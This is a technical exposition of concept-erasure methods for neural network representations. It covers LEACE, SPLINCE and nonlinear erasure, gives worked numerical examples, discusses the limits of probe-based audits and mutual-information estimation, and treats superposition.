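The editor applies the formula from right to left, first subtracting the mean μ. Multiplying by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ of x, then *whitens* the representation, so that every direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. Q projects orthogonally onto WC, the whitened direction that covaries with the label. W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, reverses the whitening, and it equals the ordinary inverse if x varies in every direction. The result is the part of x to subtract.

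For a single concept and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − C × [CᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (CᵀΣ⁻¹C).

The term in square brackets is, up to scale, the best least-squares prediction of the concept. LEACE predicts the concept using the direction Σ⁻¹C, then subtracts a multiple of C from the representation. An orthogonal projection uses the same direction for both steps and generally changes the representation more.

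Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with four equally likely points, whose second coordinate is the sum of the first coordinate and the label:

| Label | Representation | Orthogonal projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Here μ is zero and C is (0, 1), so an orthogonal projection deletes the second coordinate. The rows of Σ are (1, 1) and (1, 2), which gives Σ⁻¹C = (−1, 1) and CᵀΣ⁻¹C = 1. LEACE therefore subtracts x₂ − x₁, which is the label, from the second coordinate, leaving a copy of the first coordinate in its place. Both edits erase the label completely, but the mean squared change is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE.

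Earlier methods searched for the subspace to delete. *Iterative nullspace projection* trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail. *Adversarial erasure* trains a projection and a concept predictor against each other. On the four points, a least-squares classifier uses the direction (−1, 1). Projecting it out leaves only the sum x₁ + x₂, which is 3 or −1 for the label +1 and 1 or −3 for the label −1. The means still differ, so the iterative method deletes the remaining direction and leaves nothing.

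Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) generalise this example in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. They construct a concept that an editor can always remove by deleting r dimensions. After a mixing of the coordinates that loses no information, a version of the iterative method deletes 2r dimensions instead. The number of directions such a method removes is therefore a poor estimate of the block size a concept family needs.

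### One projection for a whole family

With m concepts, each input has m labels, and C becomes a matrix with one column per concept. Q now projects onto the span of the columns of WC. The condition AC = 0 and the formula stay the same, and the proof works for any number of columns. The edit removes as many dimensions as C has independent columns, which is at most the number of independent labels.

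When every input belongs to exactly one class, LEACE removes at most one dimension fewer than the number of classes, because each input's labels add up to 1. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360, and a classifier could still identify the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

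The concepts in a family can also overlap, as when a text is about both genetics and ecology. For such labels, Belrose and colleagues claim the joint result only for squared error. But each concept on its own still divides the inputs into two classes with equal means, so the full theorem applies to each concept separately. In this sense, a certificate for a block is as rigorous as one for a single direction.

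The toy network with red, blue and grey objects shows that the choice of projection affects how much other information survives. The columns of C span (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0), the two directions the engineer deleted in her repair. Her orthogonal projection reduced the size signal in the third coordinate from 1 to 0.8. LEACE also removes both hues, but it subtracts half of the first coordinate from the third and replaces the first two with constants. Small objects become (1/3, 1/3, 1/6) and large ones (1/3, 1/3, 7/6), so the size signal is still 1. LEACE can preserve the full signal here because hue and size are uncorrelated in the six objects.

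The list also has to be complete. If the engineer lists only red, LEACE leaves unchanged the combination x₂ + x₁/2, which is 0 for grey objects, 0.5 for red and 1 for blue. The mean for objects that aren't red is also 0.5, so red is linearly guarded, but a nonlinear probe can identify every red object by testing whether the value is 0.5. Adding blue to the list removes this combination, so listing the whole family also improves the removal of red.

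An editor can erase the concepts one at a time if she recomputes the covariances after each step. A later linear edit cannot undo an earlier one, since multiplying a zero covariance by any matrix gives zero. With exact covariances, the result is the same as erasing the whole list at once. It is a mistake to fit every projection to the original representation and then apply them in sequence, because the first projection changes the direction in which the second concept covaries with the representation.

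### Combinations of concepts

A representation can reveal information about combinations of concepts even when every concept on a complete list is guarded. Suppose two concepts, coded +1 for present and −1 for absent, each occur in half of all inputs, independently of each other, and one coordinate of the representation is the product of the two labels. The coordinate's mean is zero whether or not either concept is present, so both concepts are guarded. But the coordinate shows whether the two labels agree, so anyone who knows one label can work out the other. This matters when a combination makes a text dangerous, such as a pathogen together with a method of producing it.

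The editor can close this gap by adding the product to the list of labels, but the edit then removes a third dimension. For m concepts, she needs one label for every non-empty subset, or 2^m − 1 in total. Five concepts have 5 single labels, 10 products of two, 10 of three, 5 of four and 1 of all five. Guarding every combination can therefore remove 31 dimensions, while guarding only the individual concepts removes at most 5. With ten concepts, the maximum is 1,023, which is more than the 768 dimensions of a standard BERT representation, so the edit could erase the entire representation.

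These figures are upper limits. A combination uses up a dimension only if it covaries with the representation in a way that the rest of the list doesn't already cover. If at most one of the m concepts can be present at a time, only m + 1 combinations exist, and m dimensions are enough for all of them. This is true of hues when each object has a single colour, but not of topics in biology, because one text can cover several.

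### Keeping a concept that correlates with the family

The concepts an editor wants to keep are often correlated with those she wants to remove. Let c be a concept to remove and t one to keep, both coded ±1 with each value equally common, and suppose they agree on 80 per cent of inputs. If the representation is (c, t), LEACE turns it into (0, t − 0.6c). This reduces the second coordinate's covariance with t from 1 to 0.64, so a later layer that uses that coordinate to detect t receives a weaker signal.

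*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes an edit called SPLINCE that prevents this loss. Let T be the covariance of the representation with the labels to keep. SPLINCE is the edit that changes the representation least while satisfying two conditions: AC = 0, which guards the concept, and AT = T, which leaves the covariance with those labels unchanged.

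Like LEACE, it is an *oblique* projection, which deletes directions without having to move each point at right angles to what remains. In the example, it produces (0.94, 1.56) × (t − 0.6c), whose covariance with t is (0.6, 1), the same as before the edit. The stretching by 1.56 is a drawback, since an oblique projection can amplify other signals too. The edit exists only if, after whitening, no direction that covaries with the retained labels lies inside the space to be deleted. Removing more concepts enlarges this space and makes the condition harder to meet.

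Both edits keep the same single number, t − 0.6c, and differ only in where they put it and how they scale it. A linear classifier retrained on either output can undo the difference. Holstege and colleagues prove that any two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions after retraining, provided the classifier has no regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and its loss has a unique minimum. SPLINCE therefore makes a difference when the retraining includes such a penalty or when the later layers stay frozen. People who edit language models usually leave those layers frozen because retraining even the last one takes a lot of compute.

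Neither edit hides c from someone who knows t. Among inputs with t = 1, t − 0.6c is 0.4 if c = 1 and 1.6 if c = −1. The sign of t − 0.6c always equals t, so using that sign as the guess for c is right 80 per cent of the time, even though c is linearly guarded.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this kind of leak is unavoidable whenever c and t are correlated and the edited representation still has a different mean for each value of t. The total covariance with c is the average covariance within the two groups of t plus a term for the differences between the groups. When that second term isn't zero, the total can be zero only if some covariance within a group cancels it. SPLINCE preserves the difference between the groups by design, so it must leave such a covariance.

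He and colleagues tested whether LEACE could remove information about chest tubes from representations of 19,237 chest radiographs while keeping information about collapsed lungs. About 88 per cent of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. After LEACE, attackers who saw only the edited representations identified tubes less well than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so the edit would pass an audit that uses the diagnosis as its baseline. But attackers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

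Their alternative applies LEACE to a vector of two labels, one for the chest tube within each diagnosis, and removes at most two dimensions. It guards the tube within each diagnosis but not overall. In the example with c and t, it would keep only t, which reveals c only as far as the two are correlated. On the radiographs, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers of the diagnosis had lost to LEACE. Leakage within diagnoses stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's, so the demonstrated gain was in selectivity. An editor has to choose between the within-group and overall guarantees, and the choice depends on whether inferring the family from a retained concept, like hue from lightness in the colour network, counts as a failure.

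### Classifiers with more than two classes

A guarded representation usually feeds another classifier. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines whether that classifier's predictions can reveal the concept when the classifier is log-linear, meaning that it turns linear scores into probabilities. A concept is ε-guarded if the best log-linear model for predicting it from the representation reduces cross-entropy by less than ε compared with a constant guess.

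For a classifier with two classes, they prove that the predictions also leak less than ε. The proof assumes guardedness against models that output only two probabilities, one on each side of a threshold. LEACE alone doesn't satisfy this assumption, because equal class means don't ensure it. In the earlier example with eight numbers, the means are equal, but a threshold at zero still separates most of the inputs.

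With more classes, the predictions can reveal the concept completely. Suppose that the representation has two coordinates, symmetrically distributed around zero, and that the concept is present in two opposite quadrants of the plane and absent in the other two. The mean representation is then the same whether the concept is present or absent. Consider a classifier with four classes and the scores x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Although each score is linear, choosing the highest is a nonlinear step, and it identifies the quadrant. A second linear classifier can then determine the concept from the predicted class.

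Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT representations of short biographies, after removing gender with an adversarially trained projection. Log-linear models could then predict gender at most 2 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the majority gender. But when the researchers trained an intermediate classifier to leak as much gender information as possible, four to eight classes were enough to recover gender perfectly. This adversarial classifier did not predict professions. In the two-class experiments, classifiers that did predict professions leaked much less than adversarial ones.

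Belrose and colleagues report a similar problem with ordinary training. They measured the gap between genders in how often a classifier recognised members of a profession. LEACE reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Refitting the classifier to the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent but also raised the gap to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. They relate this to leakage through multiclass probabilities. The same concern applies to language models, whose output layer assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens.

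### Estimated covariances and unlisted concepts

In practice, an editor estimates C and Σ from a sample. LEACE then makes the class means equal on that sample, but not necessarily on new data. Jin and colleagues point out that a logistic regression trained on the fitting sample must perform at chance, because its gradient is zero from the start. Its failure confirms that the edit was computed correctly but provides no evidence about other inputs. They recommend using separate datasets to fit the edit, train a new attacker and evaluate that attacker.

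He and colleagues show that, for a strong concept, the squared difference between the class means that remains on new data is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the size of the fitting sample. For a concept present in half of the inputs, a rough calculation gives 4d/n in whitened coordinates. With 1,024 dimensions and 10,000 examples, the squared difference is 0.41, so the class means are 0.64 standard deviations apart. If the classes are normally distributed, an attacker who knew the direction of this gap could rank an input with the concept above one without it about 67 per cent of the time. A real attacker would do somewhat worse because they would have to estimate the direction.

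This problem is harder for families because some of their concepts are rare. The error depends mostly on the smaller class, so the mean for a concept with 100 examples is poorly estimated however large the rest of the sample is. Combinations are rarer still. If five independent concepts each occur in a tenth of inputs, all five occur together in one input in 100,000. The 31-dimensional certificate may therefore be valid in theory even when nobody has enough data to compute the projection. Ravfogel and colleagues leave the exact bounds for finite samples to future work.

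A change in the data can also invalidate the certificate. The output t − 0.6c hides c from linear predictors only while the labels t and c agree 80 per cent of the time. If the same edit is applied to inputs where the labels are independent, the output's mean is −0.6 for c = 1 and 0.6 for c = −1, so a linear predictor can detect c again. Disconnection holds for every input, so a change in the data cannot invalidate it.

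An edit can guard some concepts that nobody listed. Because covariance is linear in the label, an edit that guards red and blue also guards every weighted sum of their labels, including "has a hue" in the toy network. The theorem does not cover any other unlisted concept. The labels can also be wrong. For their largest experiments, Belrose and colleagues used part-of-speech tags that another program had assigned, so the guarantee applies to that program's tags, including its mistakes.

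### What happens in later layers

A linear layer preserves guardedness, but a nonlinear one can destroy it. For example, the combination that was 0 for grey objects, 0.5 for red and 1 for blue guarded red because its mean was 0.5 for both red and non-red objects. If the next layer subtracts 0.5 and applies a ReLU, grey and red objects give 0 and blue ones give 0.5. The mean is then 0 for red objects and 0.25 for the others, so a linear predictor can detect red again. A certificate for one layer therefore doesn't cover the layers after it.

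Belrose and colleagues respond by applying LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. They fit and apply an edit at the first layer, pass the edited representations to the next layer, and repeat through the last layer. Fitting all the edits to the original network would not be enough, because each edit changes the inputs to every later layer. They also had to limit the projection at some layers, because it otherwise made the representations grow until the computation failed.

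The experiments scrubbed part-of-speech information from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia, using about 4 million tokens to fit the edits and another 4 million to evaluate them. One control deleted random subspaces of the same rank. The other was SAL (spectral attribute removal), which deletes the same directions as LEACE but by orthogonal projection. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte of text. The last column is the error from predicting each token by its overall frequency, ignoring context.

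| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

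Belrose and colleagues take the rise in error as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. The comparison with random subspaces supports this, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. For LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the error by 1.04 bits and SAL by 2.55, although both guard the same labels. They attribute the difference to unintended damage by SAL.

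LEACE probably also caused some collateral damage. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than a predictor that ignores context and so needs no information about parts of speech in the surrounding text. Their later layers were probably receiving inputs unlike any in training. The certificate for the labels can hold whether the harm to everything else is small or large.

Concept scrubbing guarantees that no linear predictor can find the tags in a layer's input (on the fitting data), but the layer itself is nonlinear and may use what a linear predictor misses. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies scrubbing to syntax in models trained for translation and semantic parsing. It checks the removal with linear probes at the encoder's final layer and concludes that nonlinearly encoded features should have a negligible effect. The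 probes can't support that conclusion, because scrubbing is designed to make linear probes fail. The paper argues more convincingly that the models must have relied mainly on linearly encoded syntax, because removing all the syntactic labels badly damaged performance on both tasks. Word-to-word translation, which doesn't require syntax, became only slightly less accurate, so general damage is unlikely to explain the whole loss. But this is evidence about what the models used, and a feature they didn't need for those tasks could still be present.

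## What nonlinear predictors can still find, and what tests can show

A concept has been removed from a representation only if the representation's whole distribution is the same whether or not the concept is present in the input. Equal class means are not enough, because attackers and the network's later layers can use nonlinear functions to detect other differences.

### Equal means, different distributions

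Suppose a representation is a single number. It is −2 or 2, equally often, when the input contains the concept, and −1 or 1, equally often, when it doesn't. Both classes have mean zero, so a logistic regression gives the number no weight and is right half the time. A quadratic probe also receives the square of the number, which is 4 when the concept is present and 1 when it isn't, so it classifies every input correctly.

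An editor could also equalise the variances, but the classes might still differ in shape. Suppose the number x is −1 or 1 with equal probability when the concept is present. When it is absent, x is 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so a logistic regression on x and x² learns nothing. But (x² − 1)² is 0 for every input with the concept and at least 1 for every other input. More generally, two distributions can have the same averages for any finite list of powers of x and still differ.

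In principle, linear scores can detect any difference between two distributions. Cramér and Wold proved in 1936 that two distributions are identical if every linear score has the same distribution under both. So if no threshold on any linear score beats chance, no other predictor can either. In the first example, a threshold at 1.5 classifies three in four inputs correctly. But an auditor with limited data can't check every score in a space with thousands of dimensions.

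### Editing against a nonlinear probe

Many nonlinear methods train a probe, change the representations until it fails, and repeat with a new probe. MANCE, the method that Avitan proposes, adds a constraint to limit collateral damage. Each change has to stay close to the region that natural inputs occupy, which the method treats as a curved surface, or manifold, with fewer dimensions than the full space. The strongest version, MANCE++, has five steps:

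1. LEACE equalises the class means.
2. A second projection deletes the two directions along which the variances of the classes differ most.
3. A neural probe with 512 hidden units learns to predict the concept from the result. Its gradient at each representation shows which way to move to change the prediction fastest.
4. For each representation, the method finds the nearest unedited ones and calculates the main directions in which they vary. It projects the gradient onto these directions and gives more weight to those with more variation.
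5. It shrinks the representation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

The last two steps run for 60 rounds. A new probe replaces the old one every eight rounds, since it may find information that the old one missed.

Avitan tested the method in 119 settings. The 39 text settings combine 13 language models with three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other 80 are image settings, which combine each of 40 facial attributes with two sets of retained attributes. Residual information is the accuracy of a new neural probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the majority class. Collateral damage is the fall in accuracy on the retained concepts. The table gives average residual information in the text settings, in percentage points, under two limits on collateral damage.

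| Method | Residual, damage up to 1 point | Settings at chance | Residual, damage up to 5 points | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| LEACE and the variance step | 9.6 | 12 of 30 | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear method | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |
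| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

Each average includes only the settings in which the method stayed within the damage limit. The second number in each pair is the number of those settings. Obliviator's row is uncertain because another table in the paper shows it within the limit in only 13 settings.

The first two rows show the same pattern as the numerical examples. For gender, 14.8 points of residual information remained after the mean and variance steps, and the full method reduced this to 1.0. Removing sycophancy required no nonlinear step. Removal from images was harder when the retained attributes were closely correlated with the target. MANCE++ kept damage within 1 point for 39 of 40 attributes when the correlations were weakest, but for only 19 when they were strongest.

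The table is useful for comparing methods, but the 0.0 is weak evidence that no information remains, for three reasons. First, "at chance" means within half a point of the majority guess, but the test sets can't measure accuracy that precisely. The text set, with 2,400 items, measures it to within about 2 points, and the image set, with 300, to within about 6. Second, the evaluation uses the same test data to pick the best round for each method, which favours results close to chance. Third, the probe that measures residual information is weaker than the one inside the method. It has 128 hidden units and trains for 200 steps, compared with 512 units and 800 steps. Avitan describes the results as measurements under a fixed protocol, not guarantees.

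### The cost of perfect erasure

An edit that removes a concept completely must give inputs with and without the concept the same representations. If every input kept a distinct representation, a lookup table from representations to labels could identify the concept perfectly, even if trained probes did poorly. MANCE moves representations, but nothing in the procedure ensures that they merge in this way.

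Merging also destroys other information, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, calculate the minimum loss. They use *mutual information*. I(Z; A) is the average number of bits that the edited representation Z reveals about the concept A, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. H(X | A) is the number of bits still needed to identify the original representation X once the concept is known. Since Z depends on A only through X,

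I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A).

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero, and the second can't exceed H(X | A). The edit therefore loses at least as many bits as X contained about the concept. The paper assumes that X comes from a finite set and that each possible X belongs to only one class, so the minimum loss is H(A), the entropy of the concept.

Suppose a representation is equally likely to be x₁, x₂, x₃ or x₄, and only x₃ and x₄ contain the concept. Identifying the representation takes two bits. An edit that merges x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ hides the concept and keeps one bit. Perfectly removing hue, when twelve hues are equally common, loses at least log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Perfectly removing ten independent concepts, each present in half of all inputs, loses at least 10 bits, which is about half of the information in a collection of a million equally likely representations.

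Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say that an edit can't achieve this minimum loss if the probabilities within one class aren't a rearrangement of those in the other. That is true of deterministic edits, but an edit that uses randomness can do it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equally likely within their class, while x₃ and x₄ have probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 within theirs:

| Original | Edited representation |
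|---|---|
| x₁ | always a |
| x₂ | b or c, half the time each |
| x₃ | a two thirds of the time, b one third |
| x₄ | always c |

In both classes, the edited representation is *a* half of the time, and *b* and *c* a quarter of the time each, so it contains no information about the concept. Someone who also knows the class can still recover the original representation exactly, which is the paper's condition for achieving the minimum.

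Knowing the probabilities is harder. In the synthetic experiments, the set of representations is finite, and the method removes the concept completely. For real text embeddings with 3,072 dimensions, the method has to estimate the distribution of each class from samples. The proof then covers only the estimated distributions, so testing is again needed to find how much information about the concept remains under the true ones.

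### A theorem that assumes independence

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, avoid estimating these distributions by training an autoencoder. They assume that X is a one-to-one function of two independent variables, the concept C and everything else, U. The encoder turns X into a code Z, which serves as the edited representation. The decoder receives both Z and the concept label and tries to reconstruct X. Since the decoder already has the label, the code doesn't need to contain it. The training loss is

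reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(Z, C),

where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures statistical dependence. With a suitable choice of kernels (functions that measure how similar two inputs are), its true value is zero only if Z and C are independent.

Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code Z is independent of the concept C, then I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U). The code then retains as much information about X as any edit that hides the concept could. They call such a code perfectly nonlinearly guarded. The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the concept is absent from the code. It does guarantee selectivity, because perfect reconstruction shows that the code has lost nothing except the concept.

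As the paper acknowledges, training doesn't guarantee either assumption. Training reduces an estimate of HSIC computed from batches of data, and some dependence can remain even when the estimate is low. The loss is not convex, so training may not find its minimum, and reconstruction is never perfect in practice. The paper proves a bound on how much of U is lost when reconstruction is imperfect, but it doesn't bound how much of C remains.

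The independence of U and C is an assumption about the data, and training cannot guarantee it. It fails, for example, when gender is correlated with profession. In a simulation with four classes, Simai and colleagues gradually made the concept depend on one coordinate of U. Probes for the concept stayed near chance (25 per cent accuracy), while the code lost more and more of that coordinate and kept the others almost intact.

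On BERT representations of short biographies, a neural probe identified gender correctly 54.7 per cent of the time after the edit, against 53.7 per cent for always guessing the majority. Accuracy for profession fell from about 80.5 to 72.3 per cent. On a set of tweets labelled by race, as inferred from dialect, the result depended more on the type of probe. Guessing the majority was right 50.1 per cent of the time, while a neural probe reached 52.9 per cent, a support vector machine 56.0 and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the most similar training examples, 57.3. An auditor who tried only the neural probe would therefore have missed more than half of the 7.2-point gain over guessing that the nearest-neighbour classifier achieved.

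### What a failed probe shows

If a probe beats chance on held-out data by more than sampling error can explain, it proves that residual information exists. A probe that fails establishes only a limit on its own accuracy. Suppose it gets 50.3 per cent right on 10,000 test items, half of them with the concept. The standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005,

or half a percentage point, so the probe's true accuracy is between about 49.3 and 51.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A million test items would narrow the margin to 0.1 points, but the result would still describe only this probe.

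The margin of error grows slowly with the number of probes tested. If an auditor fixes K probes before looking at the test data, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that every measured accuracy is within √(ln(40K) / 2n) of the true one, where n is the number of test items. With n = 10,000, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one probe and 3.0 for a million.

There are far more than a million possible probes, though. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units that takes a 768-dimensional BERT representation as input has about 100,000 weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 3.2 million possible networks, and by this formula the auditor would need about 11 billion test items to cover them all to within one point. The auditor would also have to find the best of these networks, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

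*TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) draws a stronger conclusion than a probe's failure to predict gender can support. The method decomposes the final layer of a language model into latent dimensions, deletes those that matter most for predicting gender relative to occupation, and tests the rest with a neural probe. The paper argues that this destroys the information instead of hiding it from linear models, so that "no model can access it". But deletion destroys only what the deleted dimensions alone contained. The remaining dimensions may also encode gender, and one kind of probe can't rule this out. Information about gender can be highly redundant. In the same paper, a model trained on biographies without explicit gender words such as "he" and "her" could still predict gender with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

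A probe can also fail on information that a simple transformation would expose. Simai and colleagues tested an earlier method that changes toxic text representations to match the mean and covariance of non-toxic ones. After the edit, new probes detected toxicity with 71.3 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the 71.4 per cent possible from the topic alone. But the edit was invertible, so it had not destroyed the information. When the researchers applied the inverse, accuracy rose to 84.9 per cent, close to the original 86.8.

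The size of the test set also matters. Simai and colleagues measured the dependence between their edited tweet representations and the race labels, then compared it with the dependence after randomly shuffling the labels. They tested 20 separate samples of each size, with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. They detected dependence in none of the samples with 1,000 tweets, 4 of those with 2,000 and 13 of those with 5,000. If the representations were independent of the labels, they would have detected dependence in about one sample in 20 at every size. Some dependence clearly remained, but an auditor with 1,000 tweets would probably have missed it.

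### Estimating mutual information from samples

Mutual information doesn't depend on the choice of probe, so a guaranteed estimate of it would show whether any predictor could still find information about the concepts. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on such guarantees. If a method computes a lower bound from N samples and is right at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution, then with at least 96 per cent probability the bound it reports is no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For 10,000 samples, that is about 23 nats. A binary concept contains at most 0.69 nats and ten of them at most 6.9, so this limit doesn't prevent an auditor from detecting residual information.

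Certifying absence requires an upper bound, which the theorem doesn't provide. No useful upper bound can hold for every distribution. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely representations. In one scenario, a new coin toss decides the label each time a representation appears, so the representation carries no information about the label. In the other, a single coin toss has permanently fixed each representation's label, so the representation determines the label completely. A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain no repeated representations, and without repeats the two scenarios can't be distinguished. A method that reliably gives a valid upper bound in the second scenario must report at least one bit there, so it will almost always report at least one bit in the first as well.

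An upper bound therefore requires an assumption, such as that similar representations tend to have similar labels. Linear guardedness can be proved without one because it covers only linear predictors.

### From one concept to a family

After a deletion, an auditor has to search the remaining dimensions. Deleting one direction from a 4,096-dimensional representation leaves 4,095 dimensions, and deleting forty leaves 4,056. Searching for a given concept is therefore about equally hard in both cases, but a family of concepts is harder to test because it has more labels.

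An auditor can cover the 1,024 possible combinations of ten binary concepts with the same 1,023 labels that linear guardedness would require. Testing each label at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about 51 false alarms even if nothing remained. A stricter threshold corrects for this but widens the margin on 10,000 items from about 1 percentage point to 2, provided that the concepts are independent and each occurs in half of the inputs. The number of labels is therefore manageable, although each result still applies only to the probe that produced it.

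Rare combinations are a bigger problem. Even in this balanced case, each combination occurs only about ten times in 10,000 items, so a probe's accuracy on it can be estimated only to within about 31 percentage points. In real data, many combinations are much rarer. One that occurs once in 10,000 inputs has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000. If that combination is the dangerous one, the audit may not test it. Adding random samples helps only slowly, so the auditor would do better to collect or write examples of rare combinations deliberately.

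### Verifying an edited network

Formal verification can cover every input in a bounded region, including those that no test set contains. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply it to image networks with some components fixed at constant values. They give the original network and the edited copy the same input, and use a verifier to check whether the outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ within a small region around each chosen image. If the verifier proves that they can't, fixing those components changes the output by at most δ anywhere in those regions.

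This certifies that behaviour is selective within the regions, not that a concept is absent. The edited network's outputs stay close to the original's, so if the original recognised a concept there, the edited one probably does too. The solver proofs by Uddin and colleagues show the opposite, that a skill is gone from the output throughout a region. Neither paper certifies that an edited representation contains no information about a concept.

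Hadad and colleagues also give an example that shows why an editor should evaluate a block as a whole. A small circuit has three components with outputs x₂, x₁ and x₁, each 0 or 1. It combines them with exclusive or, so the two copies of x₁ cancel and the result is x₂. Deleting any one component changes the result, which makes all three look essential, but deleting both copies of x₁ at once leaves the result unchanged.

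In principle, a similar method could certify absence for a concept like hue, because a program can generate pairs of inputs that differ only in hue. A verifier would have to prove that the edited representations of each pair are at most a distance δ apart. Because a probe can amplify even a tiny difference, the system would also have to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. No predictor, linear or nonlinear, could then tell which member of a pair it had received with accuracy above Φ(δ / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For δ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the limit is 52 per cent.

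That figure assumes that both members of each pair are equally likely and that an attacker sees only one noisy copy. An attacker who could average 100 copies, each with fresh noise, could reach 69 per cent. The noise would also obscure any retained concept that changes the representation by much less than σ. The approach does not work for biology, because nobody can generate pairs of texts that differ only in whether they involve biology.

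## Removing a family when other concepts share its dimensions

Deleting all the directions that encode a family can damage concepts the editor wanted to keep, even if she knows those directions exactly, because networks often store several concepts in the same dimensions. This geometric overlap alone limits how selective the deletion can be. The limit is often mild for a single direction, but it can be severe for a block of directions, even when each concept in the family overlaps only slightly with the concepts to keep.

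### How concepts come to share dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this sharing with small networks that had to store five input features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

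A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with d. Overlapping directions interfere, because a signal along one also registers along the others. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and a ReLU can filter out small false signals. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

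Deleting one of the pentagon's directions by projection leaves only one dimension. The other four features then lie on a single line, at 0.95, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.95. The two features on each side of zero used to point in different directions, but now differ only in strength. A value of 0.59 could mean that the feature at 0.59 is fully present or that the feature at 0.95 is present at 62 per cent strength.

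Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure sharing by a feature's *capacity*, the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. Let wᵢ be the vector that feature i adds to the representation when it is present. Its capacity is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i. Capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all features together can't exceed the number of dimensions. For two features of length one at an angle θ, the formula gives 1 / (1 + cos² θ):

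| Angle between the features | Capacity of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 2 |
| 60° | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 30° | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| 0° or 180° | 0.50 | 1 |

A feature's capacity also depends on its length. If two features are at 60° and one is twice as long as the other, the longer one has a capacity of 0.94 and the shorter one has a capacity of 0.5. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 0.4, and the total is 2, the maximum for two dimensions.

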